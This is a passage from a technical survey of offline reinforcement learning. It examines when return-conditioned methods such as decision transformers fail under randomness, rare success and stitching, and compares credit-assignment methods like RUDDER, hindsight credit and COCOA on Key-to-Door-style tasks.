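Asking for the highest return works here only because the luckiest episodes also include the key. Suppose an agent without the key had a 1% chance of finding a golden apple worth 20 points. The highest possible return would then be 30, and a model asked for 30 would leave the key and earn 5.2 on average instead of 9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how, in general, asking for a high return when outcomes are random favors actions with a high upper tail of returns rather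 than a high average.

More data doesn't correct this, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* with a small gambling task. The agent can take a sure reward of 1 or choose one of two gambles, one of which gives 1 half of the time but averages −2.5. The recorded agent chose each of the three actions equally often, so this gamble accounts for a third of the episodes that returned 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore chooses this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17. It has learned the probabilities in the data correctly, but acting on them earns less than always taking the sure reward.

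### A guarantee for nearly deterministic tasks

Decision transformers belong to return-conditioned supervised learning, the family of methods that take a requested return as input. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove how close such a method comes to the return requested. Their Theorem 1 covers tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and a model that has learned the probabilities in the data perfectly. It makes three assumptions:

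1. Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
2. Near-determinism: each action in each state leads to one particular reward and next state, except with a probability of at most ε. The starting state itself may be random.
3. Consistency: after each step, the target falls by the reward received.

The average return then falls short of the request by at most

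ε (1/α + 2) H²

The proof relies on terms cancelling between steps. At each step, the model multiplies the recorded agent's probability of an action by P(R | s, a) / P(R | s), where R is the return still to come. When these ratios are multiplied over an episode of a deterministic task, each numerator cancels the next step's denominator, because the chance of earning the rest of the return after an action equals the chance of earning it from the next state. Only sequences of actions that earn exactly the requested return keep a positive probability. Randomness makes each cancellation inexact by up to about ε/α. There are H steps, and a failure can lose up to H points, which gives the factor H².

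If the task is fully deterministic and the data contain the best possible return from each starting state, requesting that return gives an optimal policy. A little randomness quickly weakens this guarantee. With α = 1/4 and 100 steps, ε must be below about 0.00002 for the theorem to guarantee a return within one point of the request.

The apples in the running example violate near-determinism, since a coin toss decides 10 of the points. If the agent could see at the start whether there were any apples, the result of the toss would be part of the starting state, and the theorem would apply. The user would then have to ask for 14 when there are apples and 4 when there are none, but users rarely know the best return for each starting state.

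### A task with no right target

In the golden apple example, a user could still get the key by asking for 14 instead of 30. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a one-step example with two actions in which no request works. With ε = 0.1, the better action earns 1 point 90% of the time and the worse action does so 10% of the time. The recorded agent chose the better action in only 10% of its episodes.

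| Action | Episodes out of 100 | Episodes with reward 1 | Episodes with reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Worse | 90 | 9 | 81 |

Each action produced 9 of the 18 successes, so a model asked for a return of 1 chooses between the two actions with equal probability and earns 0.5 on average. A model asked for a return of 0 chooses the better action once in 82 times. The data contain no other returns to ask for, although always choosing the better action would earn 0.9 on average.

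Filtered behavior cloning fails in the same way, because it imitates the same 18 successes. A Monte Carlo estimate avoids this problem because it compares the actions' average returns, 0.9 and 0.1. The data are enough to identify the better action, but conditioning on success mixes how well an action works with how often the recorded agent tried it.

### When good returns are too rare

Return conditioning can also fail when luck plays no part. In another example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, every action has a fixed result, and the agent first chooses between two branches. Each correct move earns 1 point on the good branch and half a point on the poor one, and a wrong move ends the rewards. The recorded agent moved correctly 10% of the time on the good branch and 50% on the poor one.

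On the good branch, a return of 5 takes five correct moves in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100,000. On the poor branch it takes ten, but the chance is about 1 in 1,000. A model asked for 5 therefore chooses the poor branch about 99% of the time. Only a request above H/2 rules out the poor branch, and collecting data that include such a return takes on the order of 10 to the power H/2 episodes. For a 20-step task, that is ten billion episodes.

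A method with Bellman backups needs each step to appear in the data, but not the whole sequence. The rewarding move on the good branch occurs in about one episode in twenty, so a few dozen episodes would usually include it. The method can then compute the value of repeating the move.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare their guarantee with an earlier one for a method that uses Bellman backups. The earlier guarantee doesn't require near-determinism, a known target or return coverage, but it does require networks that can represent the result of every backup. This is harder to judge than whether a network can imitate recorded actions. With limited data, the additional error in return conditioning shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving it could take 16 times as much data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether this rate can be improved.

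### Why stitching fails

Trajectory stitching means combining good parts of different recorded episodes into a better one that isn't in the data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this in general, even with infinite data. Their example has three states, here called A, B and C, and lasts two steps. In the recorded episodes that start at A, the agent goes to C half of the time and always makes the wrong move there, so it earns nothing. In those that start at B, the agent goes to C and makes the right move, which earns 1 point. The best plan from A is to go to C and make the right move.

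No episode from A has a return of 1, so the data don't determine what a model should do at A when asked for 1. A model asked for 0 goes to C half the time, and because the target is still 0, it then makes the wrong move. The user could raise the target to 1 at C, but this breaks the consistency assumption. A model that sees only the current state would then succeed half the time. A decision transformer would still fail, because its input shows that it came from A, and every recorded agent from A made the wrong move.

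TD solves this easily. From the episodes that start at B, it learns that C is worth 1 point, and a backup then passes this value to A. The same situation could arise in Key-to-Door if some recorded agents took the key but stopped before the door, while others started among the apples with the key and opened the door. TD could combine the two kinds of episode, provided the apple states show whether the agent has the key.

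A network might in principle generalize to a return it has never seen from A. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point that moves around a walled area to reach a goal. In their easier dataset, some episodes went upward from the starting area and others went from the left side to the goal. RvS, the small network without memory, did almost as well as the methods with Bellman backups, but the decision transformer failed completely. When the researchers added episodes that went right from the starting area, RvS failed too. It had succeeded before mainly because the most common recorded action happened to be the correct one.

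### Where return conditioning lost and won

The same researchers also tested return coverage in an open area with the goal in the center. The data came from 100 random walks that drifted toward the top right. Only the reward changed between three versions of the task:

- In the dense version, the reward rose as the point got closer to the goal. The return-conditioned methods did well, though not as well as IQL.
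- In the sparse version, the point earned a reward only inside the goal. They did much worse.
- In the "ring of fire" version, the goal earned 1 point per step, but a ring around it cost 1 point per step. They didn't achieve a positive return.

A random walk that reaches the goal usually spends longer in the ring, so almost no recorded episode has a positive return. The movements were the same in all three versions and the task was deterministic, so the results isolate the effect of return coverage well, but they come from only three training runs per method.

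On standard datasets, methods with Bellman backups beat both return conditioning and imitation in most cases. The gap was widest on AntMaze, where the recorded behavior varies a lot and a good route often has to combine parts of several episodes. Return conditioning did best on a robot-hand task, manipulating a pen, with just 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations as data. The decision transformer scored highest, IQL was close to the return-conditioned methods, and TD3+BC, which combines TD with imitation, was unstable. With 5,000 expert episodes, the methods with Bellman backups recovered.

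This suggests using return conditioning when a small dataset already contains good behavior from start to finish. However, when Bhargava and colleagues trained on only the best simulated-robot episodes, with frequent rewards, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the decision transformer needed about 20%. They also found that CQL did best when randomness was high and the data was poor.

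### Asking for an outcome the agent controls

One way to deal with luck is to change what the user asks for. Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve an outcome exactly when knowing the outcome doesn't help predict what the environment will do next. "The agent took the key" meets this condition because it carries no information about the apples, but "the return was 10" fails it because it implies that there were apples.

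Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes:

1. Sort the episodes into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and another tries to predict each next state with their help. Training rewards the first network when the clusters help predict the agent's actions, and penalizes it when they help predict the environment.
2. Calculate the average return of each cluster.
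3. Train a decision transformer on these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the running example, the clusters would ideally be "took the key" and "left the key", with average returns of 9 and 5. If a user asks for 9, the agent takes the key and earns 9 on average. ESPER computes these averages from full returns, without a Bellman backup, so they are as noisy as any Monte Carlo estimate.

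Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and on two games that involve chance. In Connect Four, the opponent sometimes fails to defend one column. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent earns 1 point for making a tile worth 128. The highest possible average return is 1 in all three tasks.

| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
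| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

(For Connect Four, the paper's text gives the decision transformer a much lower score of 0.2.) In the game 2048, the decision transformer did no better with all 5 million steps of data than with 5% of them. ESPER's returns also matched the requested returns much more closely, so a user could choose a target without first trying several.

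ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to settings. It may also work poorly when rewards are delayed. In theory, the network that predicts the next state sees the whole history, but Paster and colleagues found that it worked well without the history. If the apple states don't show whether the agent has the key, a network without the history can't predict whether the door will open, and a cluster that records whether the agent has the key would help it. Training would then push the clusters to drop that information, even though it is the one fact that matters. The experiments don't cover this case.

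*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) objects that ESPER ignores randomness in rewards and can merge two very different behaviors with the same average return. Its policy takes a learned code z for the agent's future behavior instead of a return. Training requires z to carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action provide. A separate network V(z) learns the average return that followed each code. To act, the agent samples many codes, picks the one with the highest V(z), and gives it to the policy.

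Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's average return then equals V(z), if the data match the real environment and all the networks fit perfectly. V(z) is also an average of full returns, so this method also works without Bellman backups.

Yang and colleagues tested their new method on the task with no right target, using 1,000 recorded choices. It came close to the best possible result no matter how rarely the data included the better action, while return conditioning and filtered cloning chose at random. In a second test, the agent crossed a frozen lake and often slipped sideways. With fairly good data, the new method and the decision transformer did about equally well. With the worst data, the decision transformer did little better than plain imitation, while the new method still learned reasonable policies. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve stitching.

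### Cutting the return short

A simpler fix drops the rewards that come after a chance event. UNREST, introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023), trains two networks to predict the return, one just before the next state is known and one just after. A large difference between the predictions means chance had a large influence at that step, so UNREST cuts the episode there and asks only for the reward up to the cut. In highly uncertain stretches, it ignores the return and imitates the recorded driver. It needs neither a model of the environment nor Bellman backups, and it beat strong competitors in a driving simulator by 5.2 points on familiar routes and 6.5 on new ones.

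Li and colleagues assume that a driver can concentrate on the current maneuver without considering much later ones. That assumption fails in Key-to-Door, where picking up the key matters only later, at the door. Because the apple rewards are random, UNREST would cut the episode between the key and the door, and the shortened return at the key would be zero whether or not the agent picked up the key. Li and colleagues optionally give the model the full return as well, but that return includes the random apple rewards.

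### Relabeling returns with learned values

The repairs for luck don't combine episodes. To do that, Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, bring back Bellman backups. They first train CQL on the data to get a value V for each state. Then they go backwards through each recorded episode and replace the return-to-go R with

R(t−1) = r(t−1) + max( R(t), V(s(t)) )

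A decision transformer then trains on the new labels. In the three-state example, V is 1 at C, so episodes that went from A to C get a label of 1 at A, even though they earned nothing. Requesting a return of 1 at A now leads to C. At C, a model that sees only the current state makes the right move. A decision transformer, which also sees earlier states, may still fail, because relabeling doesn't change the recorded actions, and in every recorded episode that reached C from A, the agent made the wrong move at C.

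The rule raises low returns but does not lower high ones, so it corrects only for bad luck. In the running example, the exact values would be 9 after taking the key and 5 after leaving it.

| Key | Apples | Recorded return | New label at the key step |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| taken | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| left | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A user can now ask for 9 and get the key, but a request for 10 still makes the model leave it.

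On mazes that require stitching, relabeling improved the decision transformer, but at first it still performed much worse than CQL. Yamagata and colleagues traced part of the gap to discounting. CQL's values were discounted but the recorded returns were not, so the values were often too low to replace the returns. Discounting the returns as well fixed most of this problem, although the right discount factor depended on the maze.

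| Maze, sparse reward | CQL | Decision transformer | Relabeled | Relabeled with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 94.7 | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 |
| Medium | 41.8 | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 |
| Large | 49.6 | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 |

A more direct test of stitching used a Hopper dataset with its best episodes removed. CQL beat the best remaining episode, but the decision transformer never did. The relabeled version did once 40% or more of the episodes had been removed.

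The values are least reliable when the reward is delayed. Yamagata and colleagues moved all the reward to the last step on six robot datasets, and CQL performed very badly. The relabeled decision transformer mostly scored close to the original, because low values don't replace the original labels. But on one Walker robot dataset, CQL's values were too high, and relabeling lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6. Making CQL more conservative raised it to 46.9, still below the original 51.6.

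### Asking for the best return on record

A milder fix is to choose a better target at each step, without backups. Wu, Wang and Hamaya (2023) observe in *Elastic Decision Transformer* that remembering a long stretch of a bad episode can lead the agent to continue it badly. Their model estimates the highest return that followed each length of recent history, then chooses its action using the length with the highest estimate. If the episode has gone badly so far, the model drops the earlier steps and continues as a more successful agent did from the same state.

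The estimate comes from expectile regression, a version of least squares that penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. This is ordinary supervised learning on recorded returns. Here the penalty for an estimate that is too low is 99 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount, so the result lies near the best recorded return. In the running example, the estimate just after the agent takes the key would be 13.9, although the average return is 9.

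Across six robot datasets, the elastic version averaged 63.4, compared with 52.5 for the original decision transformer and 66.7 for IQL. On one Hopper dataset it scored 89.0, while fixed histories of 20 and 5 steps scored 67.6 and 62.6. Choosing the history length therefore seems to work better than fixing it at any one value, though results with fixed lengths varied widely between runs.

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical basis for a similar idea. Its method, R²CSL, drops the consistency assumption. At every step, it sets the target to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state, instead of subtracting each reward from an initial target. If the apples in the running example give no reward, the target at the door is 4, which the agent can reach, whereas a decision transformer's target would still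 be 14.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the R²CSL policy is at least as good as any that return conditioning can reach with a consistent target. The data must include the best recorded return from each state often enough, and must cover the states that the new policy visits. However, the best recorded return may be due to luck. Suppose one action always earns 0.9 and another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. R²CSL conditions on a return of 1 and averages 0.1, while ordinary return conditioning with a target of 0.9 earns 0.9.

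Stitching of this kind is also incomplete. In the three-state example, both the elastic version and R²CSL could make the right move at C, because successful agents passed through it. But the best return recorded from A is 0, so neither method favors going to C. A Bellman backup would carry the value from C to A. Liu and colleagues extend their method to look several steps ahead and prove that with enough steps it finds the best policy the data support.

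The best return is harder to estimate when successes are rare. In a maze where 10% of the recorded episodes reached the goal, R²CSL stitched successfully when it aimed at the 95% level of the recorded returns, but not at the 85% level. When only 1% of episodes reached the goal, it needed the 99% level and failed at the 90% level. The right level is hard to choose without knowing how rare success is, and setting it too high makes the estimate follow outliers.

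R²CSL's gains depended heavily on the method it was added to. It raised RvS's average score over nine robot datasets from 58.2, its best result with a fixed target, to 66.9, but raised the decision transformer's only from 74.7 to 76.5. Adding action values learned with Bellman backups brought the decision transformer's score to 84.9. In the medium AntMaze tasks, R²CSL with RvS still succeeded less than 1% of the time.

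A user can also try several targets in the real environment. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this cautiously for tasks with a safety limit. They extend the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to continuous rewards, where two episodes almost never have exactly the same return. Under near-determinism and return coverage, the gap between the requested and the actual return is a smooth function of the request, apart from a small bias proportional to H²/√n for n recorded episodes. Each trial therefore also gives information about nearby targets. This makes the choice of target safer without adding backups, but the agent no longer learns from recorded data alone.

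### Delay, chance and rare success

Delay alone does little harm to return conditioning. If every action has a fixed result and the data contain the requested return, the bound on the shortfall is zero for a task of any length. Moving a reward to the end of an episode doesn't change the total return from the first step, so the model chooses the same action there.

Random rewards during the delay cause the problem. Suppose the apple phase has 100 apples worth 1 point each, and a coin toss decides whether the agent gets each one. The apple total then has the same standard deviation as in the running example, 5 points, but can take many more values. The key is still worth 4 points, and half of the recorded agents took it.

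| Return requested | Probability that the model takes the key | How often the return occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 58% | 1 episode in 15 |
| 60 | 78% | 1 episode in 40 |
| 70 | 95% | 1 episode in 4,200 |

The average return with the key is 54, but requesting a return of exactly 54 hardly favors taking it. A higher request favors the key more clearly, but the data contain far fewer episodes with such returns. A network can learn something from neighboring returns, so it may not need to see a return of exactly 70, though it still has to learn from the rare episodes with the highest returns. Comparing average returns takes about 25 episodes, as before.

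If only one recorded agent in a hundred took the key, the model would take it just 17% of the time, even when asked for a return of 70. Averaging would also need more data, roughly 600 episodes, to include about six with the key. With that much data, labels of 54 and 50 would completely separate the two choices, so averages like those in ESPER and *Dichotomy of Control* are the more natural fix for Key-to-Door. Relabeling with TD values would work only if the apple states showed whether the agent had the key and the door's value propagated back through the hundred steps to the key.

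## Direct comparisons, and what the test tasks measure

A task with a long delay between an action and its reward can test whether an agent remembers something it saw long ago, or whether it can learn that something it did long ago mattered. Many tasks in this field mix the two abilities, so a good score doesn't show which one the agent has. Ni and colleagues separate them by using a different number for each.

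### Memory length and credit assignment length

A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that determines its choices as fully as the whole history does. A policy that reacts only to the current image has a memory length of 1. Similarly, the memory length of a reward is the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the expected reward as well as the whole history does.

The credit assignment length of a history h is the smallest n for which

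G(n; h, a*) > G(n; h, a′) for every worse action a′

where a* is a best action and G(n; h, a) is the expected discounted sum of the next n rewards after taking action a. A policy's length is the longest among the histories it visits, and a task's length is the shortest among its optimal policies.

In the running example, taking the key and leaving it earn the same average reward for 101 steps and differ only at the door. The credit assignment length is therefore 102, the whole episode. The best policy needs almost no memory, because after taking the key it does the same thing whatever happened before. But if no later state shows the key, predicting the door's reward requires a history that goes back all 102 steps.

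Ni and colleagues estimated both lengths by hand for many published tasks, including several covered here.

| Task | Longest episode (steps) | Memory the best policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Visual Match | 600 | whole episode | at most 18 steps |
| Active Visual Match | 600 | whole episode | whole episode |
| Key-to-Door (Raposo and colleagues) | 90 | short | whole episode |
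| Catch with delayed rewards | 280 | 1 step | whole episode |
| Episodic MuJoCo | 1,000 | 1 step | whole episode |

The tasks in the last three rows make different demands, despite their similar entries. In episodic MuJoCo nearly every step adds a little to the return, while in Key-to-Door one early step decides the final reward. The credit assignment length also does not account for how much the rewards in between vary, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. In the running example the length is 102 whether the apples are worth 10 points or nothing, but Hung and colleagues found that the variation in these rewards determined whether their recurrent agents learned to fetch the key.

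### How far transformers help a TD agent

Ni and colleagues used two versions of a T-shaped maze to test each ability separately. In the Passive T-Maze, the agent starts at a sign that shows which of two goals is correct. It then walks down a long corridor to a junction and earns 1 point for turning the correct way. It gets a small penalty whenever it falls behind schedule, so it learns immediately to keep walking. The task requires a memory as long as the episode but has a credit assignment length of 1.

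The Active T-Maze puts the sign one step behind the start. Going back to look carries no penalty, but the benefit comes only at the last step, so the credit assignment length is now the whole episode as well. An agent that never looks at the sign has to guess at the junction and averages half a point.

The agents learned by TD and read their whole history with either an LSTM or a transformer. In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer agents solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the Active T-Maze, the transformer agents did better at lengths around 100, but both kinds failed at 250. In a grid-world version of Key-to-Door, the transformer agents again did better near 100 steps, and both kinds had low success at 250. Using two layers instead of one helped at lengths up to about 100 in the maze and 120 in Key-to-Door, but four layers were no better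 than two.

The same kind of network remembered the sign for 1,500 steps when the agent didn't have to go and look for it, which is good evidence that memory wasn't the obstacle. The agents in the Active T-Maze still reached the junction, so they weren't simply lost.

The discount factor, which was γ = 0.99 for all the agents, may explain part of the failure. Looking at the sign raises the expected reward by half a point, but discounting reduces that gain to about 0.04 at the start of a 250-step maze. Discounting hardly matters in the Passive T-Maze, because the decisive turn comes immediately before the reward. A discount factor closer to 1 helped TD agents on Skiing, and it might extend the limit beyond 250 steps here.

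A short credit assignment length doesn't guarantee an easy task either. When a grid-world version of Passive Visual Match required a memory of more than 120 steps, the transformer agents chose the right color only slightly more often than chance, which is one in three. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the longer apple phase, which offers more apples and so makes the final bonus a small part of the total reward.

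### Why this is no verdict on decision transformers

In these experiments, the transformer is only the memory of an agent that learns by Bellman backups. Ni and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that take a requested return as input and methods that train a transformer to redistribute rewards. A decision transformer learns from recorded episodes without Bellman backups, so it has no chain of backups that could weaken as the corridor gets longer.

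It would have a different problem in the Active T-Maze. Suppose half of the recorded agents looked at the sign and then turned the correct way, while the other half guessed without looking. All of the first group earned 1 point, and so did half of the second, so two thirds of the successful episodes begin with a look at the sign. A perfectly trained model given a target return of 1 would look two thirds of the time and average 0.83 points, whether the corridor was 20 steps long or 500. It would fall short because some of the recorded agents succeeded by guessing.

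The memory result is still relevant, because a decision transformer also has to recall the sign at the junction. In the Passive T-Maze, a transformer can do this over 1,500 steps if its input covers the whole episode.

### One name for several tasks

Scores on Key-to-Door look easy to compare, since most of the methods have one. But the researchers used different tasks under that name.

| Version | World | Between the key and the door | Source of the data |
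|---|---|---|---|
| Hung and colleagues | 3D rooms seen through a camera | apples, with varying amounts of noise | the agent's own play |
| Raposo and colleagues | grid world | 60 steps with apples worth 1 point each | the agent's own play |
| Chen and colleagues | grid world | an empty room | recorded episodes of random actions |
| Ni and colleagues | grid world, seen in part | apples, for up to about 500 steps | the agent's own play |

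Each change affects what the task measures. The empty room removes distractor rewards, and training on recorded data that include some successes removes the need to explore. In Raposo and colleagues' version, the agent soon learns to collect every apple, so the apple reward then hardly varies. Hung and colleagues deliberately kept that reward varying, which makes their version the hardest test of coping with distractor rewards.

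These differences are easy to overlook. Ni and colleagues themselves describe the versions used by Raposo and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues in a single entry, with apples in the middle phase.

### Studies that test two or more families

Few studies test more than one of the four families on the same task. The multi-key tests by Sun and colleagues covered RUDDER, temporal value transport and synthetic returns, but all three failed in the same way, so the results give no reason to prefer one over the others.

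More recently, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, compared RUDDER, synthetic returns and several other methods with their own, φ-PPO. φ-PPO reruns each recorded episode in a simulator with some of the actions chosen afresh. It credits each action according to how much the return changes, averaged over different choices of which other actions to change. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A run counted as a success if the agent chose every decisive action with a probability above 0.9 for 200 episodes in a row.

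In the first task, SkillLuck, the first of about 100 actions leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets 1 point or nothing. On the luck branch, a coin toss soon after the start determines whether it gets a similar reward or nothing, and no later action matters. The best policy chooses the skill branch and earns about twice as much on average. Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times, for up to 3,000 episodes.

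Without added noise, several competitors matched or beat φ-PPO. When every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 3, φ-PPO did better than all of them, including RUDDER and synthetic returns. The noise makes this task very hard for any method that learns from whole returns. If every one of the 100 steps has this noise, the return has a standard deviation of nearly 30, while the two branches differ by less than half a point. Plain averaging would need roughly 65,000 episodes to detect this difference, even after the agent had learned the right last action.

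RUDDER's network learns from the same noisy returns. Synthetic returns should keep most of the noise out of the credit, but the agent normally receives the original rewards too, so the noise still reaches its policy.

The second task is a combination lock with 5 to 25 steps. The right action gives no reward until the last step, where it gives 1 point. A wrong action ends the episode and gives a little less than half of what the agent could still earn by continuing. Every run began with one successful episode in memory, so the agent didn't have to discover the solution. All the competing methods failed on locks of 15 or more steps. φ-PPO still solved these, but less reliably at the longest lengths.

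RUDDER and synthetic returns get little information here, because a single success doesn't show which of its steps were necessary. φ-PPO can test this by changing the steps in the simulator, but it too failed without a replay system that favors episodes with high credit. Each episode on the lock required 16 reruns, and Li and colleagues concede that φ-PPO needed fewer episodes but not less simulation in total.

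These results show that RUDDER and synthetic returns struggle with heavy noise and rare success. The results are weaker evidence about how the methods handle ordinary delays. Neither study includes decision transformers, partly for the practical reason that a decision transformer needs recorded data, while the other three families normally collect their own.

In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, RUDDER needed between 1,603 and 10,936 episodes to learn the same small repair task, depending only on the random seed. A comparison based on one or two runs would therefore mean very little.

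### Prediction and cause

All of these tests measure how well the agent ends up playing. They don't show whether the credit went to the actions that caused the reward or only to steps that helped predict it. RUDDER's optimal redistribution shows how the two differ. If no reward arrives before the end, each later step's reward splits into two parts:

Q(s(t), a(t)) − Q(s(t−1), a(t−1)) = A(s(t), a(t)) + [ V(s(t)) − Q(s(t−1), a(t−1)) ]

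The first part is the advantage of the agent's action. The part in brackets is luck, meaning how much better or worse the new state is than expected after the previous action. In the running example, the apple phase earns +5 or −5, and all of that is luck. Luck averages zero, so it doesn't change which action looks best in the long run, but it adds noise to single episodes. Li and colleagues describe Direct Advantage Estimation, a 2024 method by Pan and Schölkopf that fits the two parts separately.

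A step can also predict a reward because it often occurs with the real cause. Suppose a doormat lies on the way to the key, and every agent that walks over the mat also takes the key. Walking over the mat then predicts the open door as well as taking the key does. RUDDER would credit the mat, because the prediction first changes there, and synthetic returns could credit either. Crediting the mat isn't wrong for the current policy, since walking over it does lead to the key. But the agent could waste time returning to the mat until it has seen enough episodes in which it walks over the mat and doesn't take the key.

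*Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* tests for control directly by counting how often each part of the state changes after each action and comparing the rates with a standard statistical test. In the running example, the agent's action would affect whether it holds the key but not whether there are apples, so only the key decision could receive credit. On the repair task, the method identified the true structure in all 20 runs. But it needs a state with a few separate parts, and according to the paper, the test is impractical for language-model agents.

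### Hindsight credit assignment

A more general yardstick asks how much more likely an action looks once we know what happened later. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, write h(a | s, s(k)) for the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it was in state s(k) after k steps. They prove that the advantage equals

A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[ Σ ( h(a | s, s(k)) / π(a | s) − 1 ) γᵏ r(k) ]

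where r̄(s) is the average immediate reward in s and the sum runs over later steps. If the action had nothing to do with reaching s(k), the ratio is 1 and the reward there drops out. If the action made s(k) more likely, the ratio is above 1. One episode can therefore update all the actions the agent could have taken, including those it didn't take.

In the running example, suppose only the last state shows whether the agent had the key. The apple states then carry no information about the first action, so their rewards drop out. At the open door, the ratio for taking the key is 1 ÷ ½ = 2, so the 4 points count in full toward that action. Half of the episodes reach an open door, so the average is +2, which is the correct advantage.

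Harutyunyan and colleagues also use the return in place of a later state. The hindsight probability is then the one a decision transformer learns when it predicts an action from a state and a return. Instead of acting on that probability, their method uses it to compute a credit of

(1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, return)) × return

This removes the need for a value function, but the proof requires that each action could have led to every possible return. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because leaving the key never leads to a return of 14. Taking the key then gets an average credit of 4.5 and leaving it gets 2.5, whereas the true advantages are +2 and −2. The better action still gets more credit, but the gap is 2 instead of 4.

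Harutyunyan and colleagues report that their methods handled noise and delayed effects on a set of small diagnostic tasks. Schubert later made two of those tasks harder and added a simplified version of Pong. With exact hindsight probabilities, the state-based method significantly outperformed ordinary time-based credit on all of the tasks. With learned probabilities, it often performed poorly because they depend on the policy, which keeps changing. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could even worsen its performance. A version given information about which parts of the state matter outperformed the original on every task and the time-based method on several.

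### Counterfactual contribution analysis

State-based hindsight credit can credit an action for rewards it did not affect. If every apple state shows whether the agent has the key, the agent could have reached those states only by its actual first action, so the method credits that action for all the apples. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues prove in *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023) that when each sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method is no better than plain Monte Carlo. Camera images come close to this extreme because almost every action changes some detail of the image.

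Their remedy, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), asks whether the agent would still have received the reward after a different action. It measures an action's contribution to a rewarding outcome u as

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

where P(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took the action, given that it later met the outcome. The outcome can be the reward itself or a description of the object that gave it. The credit is w times the reward. If the outcome contains everything needed to predict the reward and the probabilities are exact, the resulting policy gradient is correct on average.

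The table compares the credit for taking the key in each kind of episode, when the apple states show the key.

| Key | Apples | State-based hindsight credit | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| taken | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| taken | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| left | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns average 2, the true advantage, but COCOA's numbers vary much less because it ignores the apples. It can do this because the agent is equally likely to find apples with the key and without it. If an apple also gave 4 points, COCOA couldn't distinguish it from the door by reward alone, and some of the noise would return. Describing the object would let COCOA tell the two apart and avoid that noise.

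Meulemans and colleagues proved, for a task with one decision at the start and one reward at the end, that noise in the gradient estimates never decreases as the outcome includes more information about earlier actions. The reward alone gives the least noise, and Monte Carlo gives the most. They confirmed this pattern in randomly generated decision trees by comparing the estimates with exact gradients. In a simple key-and-door task, COCOA kept performing well as the distance between the key and the door increased, while state-based hindsight credit and standard methods got worse.

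Like COCOA, synthetic returns explain each reward separately. But they credit a state for predicting a reward, while COCOA compares the actions available in the same state. This comparison rules out the doormat error when the agent is already on the mat, because only the choice to take the key then changes the chance of the reward.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes luck in another way. Its method learns a summary of later events that helps predict the return but contains no information about the action, then subtracts the average return for that summary from the actual return. In the running example, the ideal summary is whether there were apples. The average return is 12 with apples and 2 without, so taking the key is credited with +2 and leaving it with −2 in every episode.

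### Five criteria for causal credit

Li and colleagues propose four criteria for credit that follows causes, and use a fifth when they compare methods:

1. Admissibility: an action that didn't affect the outcome gets no credit.
2. Power: an action that did affect the outcome gets some credit.
3. Normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one the agent was less likely to take anyway gets more credit.
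4. Effect scaling: an action with a larger effect gets more credit, other things being equal.
5. Efficiency: the credits add up to the return, measured against the return from default behavior.

The ratings of existing methods are based on a 100-step task in which only the first action affects the return, changing it by 1 point, and every reward includes noise with a standard deviation of 10. A rating of "partly" also covers methods that meet a criterion in principle but not in practice.

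| Criterion | RUDDER | Decision transformer | State-based hindsight credit | COCOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | no | no | partly | yes |
| Power | partly | no | no | no |
| Normality | no | no | partly | partly |
| Effect scaling | no | no | no | no |
| Efficiency | yes | no | no | no |

Their own method meets all five. They didn't rate temporal value transport or synthetic returns.

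Three of RUDDER's ratings agree with how it works. It fails admissibility because each random reward changes the predicted return, so the step where the reward arrives gets credit or blame. It has only partial power because explaining away can leave a real cause with no credit. Its redistributed rewards add up to the return because of the final correction.

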